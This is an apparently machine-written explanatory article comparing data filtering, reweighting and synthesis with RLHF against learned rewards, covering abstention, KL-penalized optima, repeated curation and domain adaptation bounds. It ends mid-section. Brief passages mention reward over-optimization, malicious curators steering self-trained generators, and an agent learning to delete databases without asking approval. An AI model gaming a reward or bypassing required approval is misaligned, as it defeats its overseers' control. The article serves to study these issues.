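# Can reshaping training data replace optimizing a language model against a learned reward?

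## What does it mean to replace a learned reward with reshaped data?

Developers have two main ways to steer the behavior of large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, through training. They can change the text that the model learns to imitate, or they can have the model write its own text, score each output with a second model that predicts what human judges would prefer, and adjust the first model to raise its scores. The second model is called a learned reward, and the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

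Reshaping training data is simpler and cheaper than optimizing against a learned reward, and in 2023 many companies doubted they needed anything else. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF), Lambert (2026) argues that the evidence now contradicts them, though he grants that RLHF takes more computing, data and time. How far reshaped data can replace a learned reward depends on what each method does to a model and on what "replace" means.

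### From web text to an assistant

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that such models commonly give every string a positive probability, so false statements have positive probability too.

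Pretraining fits the model's distribution to an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. It adjusts the model's parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log π(x) over the training passages x, where π(x) is the probability the model assigns to x. The result is a base model, which continues a prompt with text like its training text. In an example from Lambert, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned assistant, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

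Supervised fine-tuning does much of that conversion. Developers collect prompts x with good responses y and continue training with the same loss, the average of −log π(y | x), now computed over the response only. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, whose recipe became standard, used about 10,000 such examples, and Tülu 3 used about a million. The loss has no term for quality, so the model becomes more likely to do whatever the examples do.

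### Why models invent answers

Assistants often make up an answer when they should admit uncertainty, and this fault illustrates the choice between data and reward well. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues' explanation starts in pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer a birthday that its data barely mention, yet a model that matches the overall statistics of its data will spread probability over dates. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the corpus appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least about a fifth of birthday facts wrong, even when the corpus contains no errors. Later training often fails to correct this, because most benchmarks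 give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", so guessing always has the better expected score. The problem was still there in November 2026. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge.

A model that replies "I don't know" to everything would make no mistakes but be useless, so a rule is needed for when it should abstain. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a threshold τ between 0 and 1. A correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ, and abstaining scores zero. At τ = 0.85, for example, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering scores p − τ on average, so abstaining is better whenever p is below τ.

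The arithmetic below uses an invented example. When asked for an obscure person's birthday, a model names a date in 98 of every 100 samples and replies "I don't know" in the other 2. Its developers want it to reply "I don't know" in 90.

### Learned rewards and the KL penalty

Nobody can write a program that scores tact or helpfulness. People can compare two answers, though, and RLHF starts from such comparisons. Annotators see a prompt with two responses, A and B, and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of choices, connects these picks to a numerical score r:

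P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, annotators are equally likely to prefer either one. A response that scores 1 point higher has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2 points higher has about an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them. The reward model that computes r is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this step.

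Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to work. The language model writes responses to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring responses become likelier. The usual objective is to maximize

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the responses y come from the current model π, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model as it stood at the start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

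KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as P puts probability where Q has little. In the birthday case, raising the probability of "I don't know" from 2% to 90%, while the dates keep their relative odds, gives a divergence of about 3.2 from the starting model. If the reward is 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a date, this change raises the average reward by 0.88, which exceeds the penalty only if β is below about 0.28. Developers accept the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and optimizing its score without limit can make the language model worse by that standard (over-optimization).

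KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them gives about 2.2 for the same move. Lambert shows that supervised fine-tuning also minimizes a KL divergence, but with the data first, because KL(data ‖ π) differs from the fine-tuning loss only by a constant. Fine-tuning takes its examples from a fixed dataset, whereas reinforcement learning samples them from the model being trained, so they change as the model does.

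Some rewards involve no learned model. Reinforcement learning also works with exact checkers, such as a unit test for a program or an answer key for a person's birthday. But an answer key can't determine whether an answer about a medical risk conveys the right amount of doubt.

### Filtering, reweighting and synthesis

Three quantities describe what a change of data does. The source distribution p is where the available examples come from, such as web text or a model's own samples. The target distribution q is the distribution of outputs that the developers want. The importance weight of an example is the ratio

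w(y) = q(y) / p(y)

and it says how much more often the example should occur than it does. If each source example counts in the loss in proportion to its weight, the average loss over the source equals the average loss over the target, so training on p with weights amounts to training on q. In the birthday case each "I don't know" gets a weight of 0.90 / 0.02 = 45 and each date about 0.1. Out of a thousand source examples, 20 then carry nine tenths of the total weight.

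Reweighting applies such ratios by weighting the loss or by sampling some examples more often. Weights can also apply to whole domains of text. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns one weight per domain to minimize the loss on held-out data.

Filtering is cruder, since an example either stays or goes. Dropping every date from the birthday data leaves only "I don't know", which overshoots the 90% the developers wanted. Real filters therefore work question by question. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested one in *TruthRL*, where the model wrote several lines of reasoning for each question. If the model could find the answer, the filter kept a line that reached it. If not, the filter kept a line that ended in "I don't know". The researchers then trained the model on the kept lines with supervised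 fine-tuning.

Both operations can only work with what the source contains. A distribution's support is the set of outputs to which it gives positive probability, and the weight q(y) / p(y) is undefined where the target includes an output outside the source's support. If nobody in the dataset admits ignorance, no selection from it will teach a model to do so. In principle, a language model's own samples avoid this problem because the model gives every string positive probability. In practice, an output with a one-in-a-billion chance will not turn up in any sample of feasible size.

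Synthesis avoids the gap by adding new examples. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) ran a model once on a set of training questions. They added "I am sure" to the correct answer if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong, then fine-tuned the model on the result. In a version that Wei and colleagues used for comparison, the model answers each question 256 times, and "I don't know" becomes the training answer if every attempt is wrong. In both versions, the data are specific to one model because another model would fail on different questions.

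### A filter needs a judge

Reshaping the training data does not always remove the learned reward, because the examples are often selected with the same reward model that reinforcement learning would have used. Lambert lists data filtering among the uses of reward models and devotes a chapter to rejection sampling. In that method, the model generates perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt, the reward model ranks them, and supervised fine-tuning continues on the best.

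Other ways of judging training data take fewer resources. R-Tuning used an answer key, but Zhang and colleagues also tried a version without one. They asked the model each question ten times and marked as "unsure" the half of the questions on which its answers varied most. On the two datasets where they compared the methods, this version was generally better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than the version with the key. Even hand-picked examples depend on the judgment of whoever picked them.

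Data can be reshaped without judging the answers. One arm of *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) first replaced a random 30% of the answers in a set of medical exam questions with "I don't know". Another arm replaced the answers to questions that the base model had got wrong. Random replacement can make the phrase more common, but it carries no information about when the phrase is appropriate. Both arms then used reinforcement learning with a reward that distinguished right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

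Judgments of a model's answers can also be used after training. Terven and colleagues left one model unchanged and trained a separate selector, on 8,000 question-answer pairs graded by exact match, to decide which answers to show. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the selector showed answers to 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for a filter based on the model's own confidence, and the error rate among the answers shown was 14.5% instead of 23.0%. Reinforcement learning with the same grading brought no consistent gain. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the selector scored below a policy of never answering.

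Developers who reshape data and developers who optimize a reward both rely on some kind of judgment, so the usual opposition between "data" and "reward" is inaccurate in most real cases. They differ in whether they use that judgment to choose training examples, to optimize the model directly, or to screen its outputs.

### Three senses of "replace"

A claim that reshaped data can replace a learned reward may mean that both methods have the same optimum, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any distribution. There is a good case for this, because the best model under the KL-penalized objective is a reweighted version of the starting model, with weights that grow exponentially with the reward.

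The claim may instead be about results with finite data and compute, and the birthday case shows how the answer can change. Weights of 45 and 0.1 define exactly the right target, but a model that learns it from 20 examples may also learn chance features of those examples. Wei and colleagues trained the same models by several routes on the question-answering benchmark CRAG. The figures below are their averages over four benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answering without access to documents. Responses that were neither right nor wrong were abstentions.

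| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own filtered samples | 23.8% | 48.4% | 27.8% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" written in (R-Tuning) | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, +1 if right, otherwise −1 | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, +1 right, 0 abstain, −1 wrong | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

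The rewards here came from a language model that checked answers for correctness, not from a model fitted to human preferences or from an exact program. Rewriting the data reduced wrong answers about as much as reinforcement learning with the three-valued reward did, but it also eliminated more than half of the right answers, while reinforcement learning kept most of them. With Llama 3.1 8B as the starting model, reinforcement learning produced fewer wrong answers and more right ones. This is evidence against replacement in the finite sense, for this task and these recipes. The null result of Terven and colleagues, who trained on 504 questions with a single processor, suggests that the advantage of reinforcement learning depends on budget and set-up.

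Reinforcement learning also doesn't reliably make models better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three models trained to abstain, one of them by reinforcement learning. All three abstained correctly more often, but they did so by attempting fewer answerable questions. One of them, Trust-Align 7B, went from 57.0% to 89.7% correct abstentions but attempted only 42.7% of the answerable questions.

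Finally, the claim may be that reshaping data is safer when the judge is wrong. One judge in the table wrongly gives "I don't know" the same −1 as a falsehood. Reinforcement learning against that judge nearly eliminated abstention. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone eliminated it, because that choice of data applies much the same standard, so changing the method did not fix the problem. The method may still affect how far a model exploits a judge's mistake, since a filter scores a fixed pool of examples once, while reinforcement learning keeps producing new outputs and testing them on the judge.

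These senses of "replace" can conflict. If selected data led to the same optimum as the learned reward, the resulting model would inherit every error in the reward, and the replacement would add no safety.

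## When do training on selected data and maximizing a reward lead to the same model?

Training on selected data can match the optimum of a KL-penalized reward if each example's weight grows exponentially with its reward. The filters developers mostly use give each example a weight of either zero or one, so they usually lead to a different model. The size of the difference depends on the kind of reward, and repeating the selection changes the result again.

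### The optimum of a KL-penalized reward

Take a single prompt and write base(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to output y. The reinforcement learning objective for a new model π is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y) / base(y))]

The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / (base(y) exp(r(y)/β)))

The expression base(y) exp(r(y)/β) is positive but does not sum to one over all outputs. Call its sum Z. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution, the reward tilt:

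q(y) = base(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Replacing base(y) exp(r(y)/β) with Z · q(y) in the objective leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ q)

The first term is the same for every model. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals q, so J is highest when π equals q. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) give this proof in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. They also conclude from it that even when no available model equals q, maximizing J still means finding the available model with the smallest KL(π ‖ q).

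The importance weight of an output under this target is q(y)/base(y), which equals exp(r(y)/β)/Z. An ideal reinforcement learning run therefore reweights what the base model already produces, and an output that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Conversely, for any positive weights w(y), the reward β log w(y) has the reweighted distribution as its target.

In the birthday case, suppose "I don't know" earns a reward of 1 and a date earns 0. The reward tilt then gives the developers' goal of 90% abstention when β is about 0.16. At that value, exp(1/β) is about 441, which turns odds of abstaining of 2 to 98 into odds of 9 to 1.

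Suppose a prompt has four possible outputs, A to D, with base probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. For β = 1, multiplying the probabilities by 1, e, e² and e³ gives 0.50, 0.82, 1.11 and 1.00. Dividing these by their sum, Z = 3.43, gives the second row of the table. The last row shows the probabilities after a filter that keeps only outputs with a reward of at least 2.

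| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Tilt, β = 1 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 1.76 | 0.53 |
| Tilt, β = 1/2 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 2.55 | 1.65 |
| Filter, reward ≥ 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.61 |

Halving β moves most of the probability to D and raises its importance weight from 5.9 to 13. With finite samples, weights this uneven make training noisy. Without any penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on D. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Collapse would make a chatbot worse because it would always give its single best reply.

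They read the tilt as an application of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On this reading, developers first choose a target distribution and then find a model close to it. Either step can fail independently, since the target may not reflect what people want, or the trained model may end up far from the target. Training on reweighted data and reinforcement learning can therefore have the same target but produce models that differ in how closely they match it.

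Some goals are easier to state as a target distribution than as a reward. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues give the example of a model whose texts should mention women half the time. A score for a single text can't express that goal by itself, because any one text is acceptable. A developer who measures how often the base model mentions women can calculate the weights on its texts that bring the share to half. The logarithm of those weights would serve as a reward, but only for that base model.

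### Two directions of the same divergence

Weighting the base model's samples by w(y) = q(y)/base(y) turns the fine-tuning loss into

−Σ base(y) w(y) log π(y) = −Σ q(y) log π(y) = KL(q ‖ π) + constant

Weighted maximum likelihood thus minimizes KL(target ‖ model), while reinforcement learning minimizes KL(model ‖ target). Both divergences reach zero at the same place, π = q. If the model class contains the target, the two methods have the same optimum. (A broader equivalence, between the whole RLHF pipeline and maximum likelihood on the preference data, also holds when the reward models and the language models come from matching classes.)

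If the model class doesn't contain the target q, minimizing KL(q ‖ π) and minimizing KL(π ‖ q) can give different models. KL(q ‖ π) averages over the target's outputs, so it becomes very large when the model π gives very little probability to outputs that are common under the target. KL(π ‖ q) averages over the model's outputs. It becomes large when the model often produces outputs that are rare under the target, but increases comparatively little when the model leaves out part of the target. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses the common names for these two tendencies, mode-covering and mode-seeking, where a mode is a region of high probability.

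Suppose the target is the tilt at β = 1/2, and the model can represent only two distributions: an even one that gives each of the four outputs 25%, and a peaked one that gives D 97% and the rest 1% each. KL(target ‖ model) is 0.50 for the even model and 0.75 for the peaked one, so weighted maximum likelihood yields the even model. KL(model ‖ target) is 0.75 for the even model and 0.33 for the peaked one, so reinforcement learning yields the peaked model. The reward, the base model and β are the same for both methods.

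A large language model is far less rigid than this, and the disagreement should shrink as the model gets closer to the target. It may not disappear entirely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley note that the tilt may lie outside the set of distributions that a language model's parameters can express.

The direction of the divergence also doesn't depend on where the samples come from. Distributional policy gradients, a method that Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues study, draws fresh samples from the model in training, as reinforcement learning does. It weights each sample by P(y)/π(y), where P is the target before normalization, so the update has the same form as a reinforcement learning update with P(y)/π(y) as the reward. But the method minimizes KL(target ‖ model), as weighted maximum likelihood does. It can't be maximizing the apparent reward, because the average of P(y)/π(y) is Z, the normalizing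 constant of P, under any model that covers the target. Its gradients are noisy, like those in reinforcement learning, and the researchers made it more stable by subtracting a baseline (here Z) from the weights, a standard remedy in that field.

### What a filter does to a graded reward

Filtering conditions the base model's distribution on the output passing a test. Korbak, Perez and Buckley mention a dialogue system that must never curse. The target distribution gives zero probability to any reply that contains a curse and keeps all other replies in their original proportions.

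If the reward is 1 for outputs that pass and 0 for outputs that fail, the reward tilt approaches the same target as β approaches zero. The tilt multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). In the four-output example, C and D pass and make up 20% of the base model's output. Their share rises to 40% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.2, and it approaches 100%, their share after filtering, as β approaches zero.

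C and D stay at 3 to 1 throughout, as in the base model, because they earn the same reward. Tilting on the original rewards changes the ratio of C to D to about 1.1 to 1 at β = 1 and about 1 to 2.5 at β = 1/2. Moving the threshold doesn't reproduce these ratios, since a filter that requires a reward of 3 keeps only D.

Because the filter ignores the difference between C and D, it earns less reward than a tilt with the same KL divergence from the base model. At a divergence of 1.61, the filter reaches a mean reward of 2.25, while the tilt would reach about 2.52. If the developers' β is 1, the filter does worse than no training at all. Its objective is 2.25 − 1.61 = 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the untouched base model and 1.23 for the tilt for β = 1.

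When an exact checker only passes or fails answers, all the model's samples that pass have the same reward, so filtering out the rest loses no information about the reward. Among all models that always pass, the filtered distribution is the closest to the base model by the KL divergence that RLHF penalizes. The case for replacing reinforcement learning with filtering is therefore much stronger for unit tests or answer keys than for a learned reward, whose scores are graded.

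Developers can preserve the differences in reward among examples by weighting each example by its reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats this as ordinary cross-entropy training on a new target, the source probability times the reward, normalized. In the four-output example, that target has a mean reward of 1.80. But because the weights are linear in the reward, the target depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If every reward goes up by 1, the same weighting gives a mean of 1.20 on the original scale. A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero. Exponential weights don't have this problem because a constant added to every reward cancels when the weights are divided by Z.

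### Fine-tuning on filtered data as a lower bound

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two methods at every stage of training, where the argument so far compared only their optima. They build on an older result from robotics and control. Suppose the data come from a reference distribution ref(y), which may be a human expert or another model, and let R(y) be a reward that is never negative. The model's average reward is

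Σ π(y) R(y) = Σ ref(y) · u(y) · R(y), with u(y) = π(y) / ref(y)

provided that the reference covers everything the model can produce. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Putting this into the sum gives

average reward ≥ Σ ref(y) R(y) · [1 + log π(y) − log ref(y)]

Only log π(y) in the sum depends on the model. When R is 1 for examples that pass a filter and 0 for the rest, the part of the sum containing log π(y) equals the fraction of examples that pass times the average of log π(y) over those examples. Supervised fine-tuning on the examples that pass maximizes this average, so it raises a lower bound on the model's own pass rate.

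If training starts from the reference model, u is initially 1 everywhere and the bound is exact. The bound loosens as the model moves away from the reference. In the four-output example, the pass rate and the bound both start at 0.20. Once the model has fully learned the filtered distribution, its outputs always pass, but u is 5 for both C and D, so the bound is only 0.2 × (1 + log 5), or about 0.52. Raising the bound still led to a perfect pass rate in this example because each output either always passes or always fails.

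Qin and Springenberg give a case in which training on selected data and maximizing a reward lead to different models. A player chooses between two levers. The left one wins half the time and the right one always wins. The reference player pulls each equally often. Selecting only the successful pulls removes the failures, which are the evidence against the left lever. The right lever appears twice as often as the left among the successes, so a model trained on them pulls it two thirds of the time and wins 5/6 of its games. Maximizing the reward would mean always pulling the right lever and winning every game.

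### Tightening the bound with importance weights

Their remedy, importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning (iw-SFT), keeps the filtered dataset but multiplies each example's loss by s(y)/ref(y), where s is a slightly older copy of the model in training. The closer s is to the current model, the tighter the bound. In the lever game, if training reaches its optimum before each update of the copy, the odds of pulling right double every time, from 1:1 to 2:1 to 4:1, and the model approaches always pulling right. The weights can grow without limit or concentrate on a few examples, so Qin and Springenberg clip them to a fixed range.

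They tested the method by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions to hard problems, written by Google's Gemini and selected for quality and diversity. The weighted method scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a set of American math competition problems, while plain fine-tuning on the same examples scored 56.7%. On graduate-level science questions, the weighted method scored 64.1% and plain fine-tuning scored 60.6%. The two nearly tied on an easier math test.

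AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the ten-point gain is three more correct answers. The weights also differed from those in the derivation. Qin and Springenberg had no access to Gemini's probabilities, so they used the starting Qwen model as the reference, although Qwen hadn't written the data.

Two other groups found no such gain. Zhu, Su and colleagues trained the older LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 examples in each of two fields, medicine and programming. iw-SFT averaged 33.04% on medical multiple-choice questions, against 33.44% for plain fine-tuning, and scored 25.7% on programming tasks, against 26.4%. Training on the medical data took 8.3 hours with iw-SFT and half an hour with plain fine-tuning. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long mathematical solutions. The weighted method scored 17.64% on AIME 2024, against 22.08% for plain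 fine-tuning. On a test of following instructions, the original model's score of 73.94% fell to 54.42% after plain fine-tuning and to 43.92% after the weighted method.

These models were smaller, and the loss Zhu, Xie and colleagues give weights single tokens. In the original tests, too, weighting single tokens had scored lower (63.3% on AIME) than weighting whole solutions. Even so, a tighter bound does not seem to reliably produce a better model.

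Zhu, Su and colleagues offer a reason in their analysis of dynamic fine-tuning, a related method that weights each example by the probability the current model gives it. They prove that this also tightens the bound. But examples the model already finds likely get more weight, which makes them even likelier, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. With 10,000 examples, dynamic fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's average mathematics score from 12.6% to 27.8%, compared with 16.7% for plain fine-tuning, but it left LLaMA-2-7B worse on the medical questions than before training. Adding a KL penalty for moving away from the base model raised the medical average to 42.03%, so the penalty helped reweighted data far more here than the tighter bound did. On the same questions, the reinforcement learning algorithms DAPO and GRPO reached 42.25% and 32.53%, and GRPO's score was lower than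 plain fine-tuning's.

### Repeated selection

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* notes that fine-tuning on positive examples alone keeps a model near the distribution that produced them, which limits progress until the developers draw new samples. Repeating the cycle of sampling, selecting and retraining can take the model much further. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where this cycle ends.

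They had image generators in mind. Midjourney shows a user four pictures for a prompt, the user picks one to enlarge, and the enlarged pictures end up in public datasets on which later models train. In their model of this curation, the current generator produces K candidates, and the curator picks candidate k with probability

exp(r(yₖ)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + … + exp(r(y_K)))

This is the Bradley-Terry rule extended from two options to K. The next generator then fits the distribution of the picks exactly. No step computes a reward or trains the generator on the rejected candidates.

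One round multiplies the probability of an output by K times its average chance of winning, so no probability can grow more than K-fold. With K = 2 candidates per choice, D in the four-output example rises from 5% to 8.8%, and the mean reward rises from 0.75 to 1.05. As K grows, the factor approaches exp(r(y)) divided by its average over the generator's outputs, which is the reward tilt at β = 1. In this limit, each further round multiplies by exp(r(y)) again, so after t rounds the distribution is proportional to base(y) exp(t · r(y)).

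So t rounds of retraining on picks from a very large pool give the same model as RLHF with β = 1/t. The two tilts in the table correspond to the first and second rounds. After a third round, D would have 86% of the probability and the mean reward would be 2.84.

The match depends on the curator's randomness. A curator who always took the highest-scoring output from a very large pool would move the model to D in a single round. The result also assumes that each generation of the model reproduces its training distribution exactly.

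Since β falls with each round, the penalty fades away. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so progress is fastest while the outputs vary in quality. In the limit, the generator produces only the highest-reward outputs that the first generator could produce, in their original relative proportions.

Repeated selection removes whatever doesn't score highest, even if nobody meant to select against it. Ferbach and colleagues trained a generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and in each round picked 2,500 from 50,000 generated images. When the reward was an image classifier's probability for "airplane", the generator moved toward producing only airplanes. In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in the class it rated most likely. That reward doesn't specify a class,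 but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became more uneven with each round.

### Real data, hostile curators and plural curators

Mixing original data into every round limits the drift. Ferbach and colleagues show that with λ curated samples for every original one, the average of exp(r) stays above its starting value. If curated samples make up less than 1/K of the mixture, where K is the number of samples users choose among, the KL divergence from the original distribution is also at most −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). When users choose among four pictures, the curated share must therefore be below a quarter. In the CIFAR-10 test with λ = 1/2, the class shares stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then leveled off.

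Mixing in original data and adding a KL penalty both limit how far the model moves from the original, but they lead to different models. With a half-and-half mixture and very large K, the model in the four-output example settles at a mean reward of about 1.75, almost exactly that of the tilt at β = 1. But it gives A 26% of the probability and D 45%, while the tilt gives them 15% and 29%. The original half of the data keeps A at 25% or more, however bad A is. Under a KL penalty, A would become rarer the lower its reward was. The 25% minimum does little harm if A is merely dull, but it defeats the purpose of the training if A is dangerous.

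The analysis so far assumes that all curators choose by the same reward. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) suppose that some curators are malicious, perhaps hired by a rival company, and choose by a different reward. When K is very large, each round then produces a weighted average of two tilts, one for each group. Wei and Zhang prove that the average of exp(r), where r is the honest users' reward, still rises if exp(r) correlates positively with the exponential of the malicious reward across the model's outputs. If the correlation is negative, the increase is no longer guaranteed and the honest users' reward may oscillate. They also find that adding real data isn't a sufficient defense.

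*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyzes nearly the same equation but treats both groups as legitimate. A fixed share of the choices follows one group's preference, and the rest follow the other's. If the two preferences favor clearly different outputs and neither share is too small, the model settles on a mixture of both groups' favorites instead of collapsing onto one. The proportions of the mixture are close to each group's share of the choices. In an idealized case, this mixture is also the weighted Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory for dividing gains between parties of unequal influence.

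If 30% of the curators in the four-output example rank the outputs in reverse, A earns 3 from them and D earns 0. With large K, the model settles at about 72% D and 28% A, and B and C disappear. The honest majority's mean reward rises to about 2.2 and stops there. The model loses B and C, the compromise outputs that neither group likes best, whether the 30% are saboteurs or a minority with different tastes, because the mathematics is the same.

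The experiments of Falahati and colleagues fit the theory best when the shares are equal. On CIFAR-10, they measured diversity by the entropy of the class shares, which is zero if all images belong to one class. The entropy was 0.03 with a single preference, 1.10 with two equal preferences and 1.69 with five equal preferences. With a 30–70 split between two preferences, the minority's favorites almost vanished, and the entropy was only 0.04. It would have been 0.61 if the generator had divided its output 30–70 between two classes. The researchers also retrained GPT-2, a small language model, toward two target lengths at once, with a reward computed exactly from the word count. The further apart the targets were, the more varied the lengths of its texts remained.

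## What do domain adaptation bounds say about reaching a target from other data?

An importance weight compares a known source with a known target, but developers rarely know the target that well. They want a model to behave correctly in situations that their examples hardly cover, and they often have no correct examples from those situations. Domain adaptation is the branch of learning theory that deals with this problem. A typical case is a spam filter that learns from one group of users' email and then has to work for a new user who gets different mail.

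### The bound and its proof

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider classifiers that give each input a label of 0 or 1. The source and the target each have a distribution of inputs and a correct way to label them. A classifier h comes from a fixed class H, such as all the functions that a certain network can compute. Write error_S(h) for the probability that h mislabels a source input and error_T(h) for the probability that it mislabels a target input. Then, for every h in H,

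error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here d is the HΔH divergence. It is twice the largest gap, across all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees on source inputs and how often it disagrees on target inputs. Differences between source and target that don't affect these disagreement rates don't change d, and developers can estimate it without labels.

The joint error λ is the lowest value of error_S + error_T that a single classifier in H can reach. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both source and target, so good performance on the source is a poor guide to performance on the target. Measuring λ requires labels from both domains.

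The proof uses the triangle inequality. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ, and write dis_S(h, h*) and dis_T(h, h*) for how often h and h* disagree on source and target inputs. Wherever h is wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so

error_T(h) ≤ error_T(h*) + dis_T(h, h*)

By the definition of the divergence, moving from target to source changes the rate of disagreement by at most ½ d:

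dis_T(h, h*) ≤ dis_S(h, h*) + ½ d(S, T)

And wherever h and h* disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong:

dis_S(h, h*) ≤ error_S(h) + error_S(h*)

Putting these together gives the bound, because the two errors of h* add up to λ.

### Prompts as inputs, responses as labels

For a language model, the prompt is the input and the response is the label. The theory covers only labels of 0 or 1, so it applies to yes-or-no properties of a response. Suppose an AI agent works in a company's computer systems and responds to each request by either carrying it out ("act") or first asking a person for approval ("ask"). It should act on routine requests and ask about high-stakes ones, such as deleting a customer database. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the agent can tell only these two types of request apart, so it has four possible rules.

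The training data can contain a different mix of prompts from the target. For example, high-stakes requests might make up 1% of the training examples but half of what the agent will face. This is called covariate shift if the correct response to each prompt stays the same. The responses can also differ, as they might if the examples came from senior employees who had the authority to delete databases and never asked anyone.

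The table applies the bound to a model that has learned to act on everything.

| Difference between source and target | Source error | ½ divergence | λ | Bound | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts: high-stakes requests are 1% of source, 50% of target | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Responses: employees always act; 50% high-stakes in both | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both: employees always act; 1% of source, 50% of target | 0 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

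The bound is exact in all three cases, and the agent fails equally often in each, but for different reasons. In the last row, the employees gave the wrong response to every high-stakes request, but λ is only 0.01. High-stakes requests are so rare in the source that a rule contradicting the employees on all of them has a source error of 0.01. A small λ therefore doesn't show that people in the data behaved as the model should.

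Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues also give a bound that separates the two shifts more cleanly. It replaces λ with the average difference between the source's correct labels and the target's, measured on whichever distribution makes it smaller. That difference is again 0.01 in the last row. This bound also uses a stricter distance between the input distributions, which we can't in general estimate accurately from finite samples.

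### What each change to the data can repair

The importance weight of a prompt x with a response y splits into two factors, where p is the source and q the target:

q(x, y) / p(x, y) = [q(x) / p(x)] · [q(y | x) / p(y | x)]

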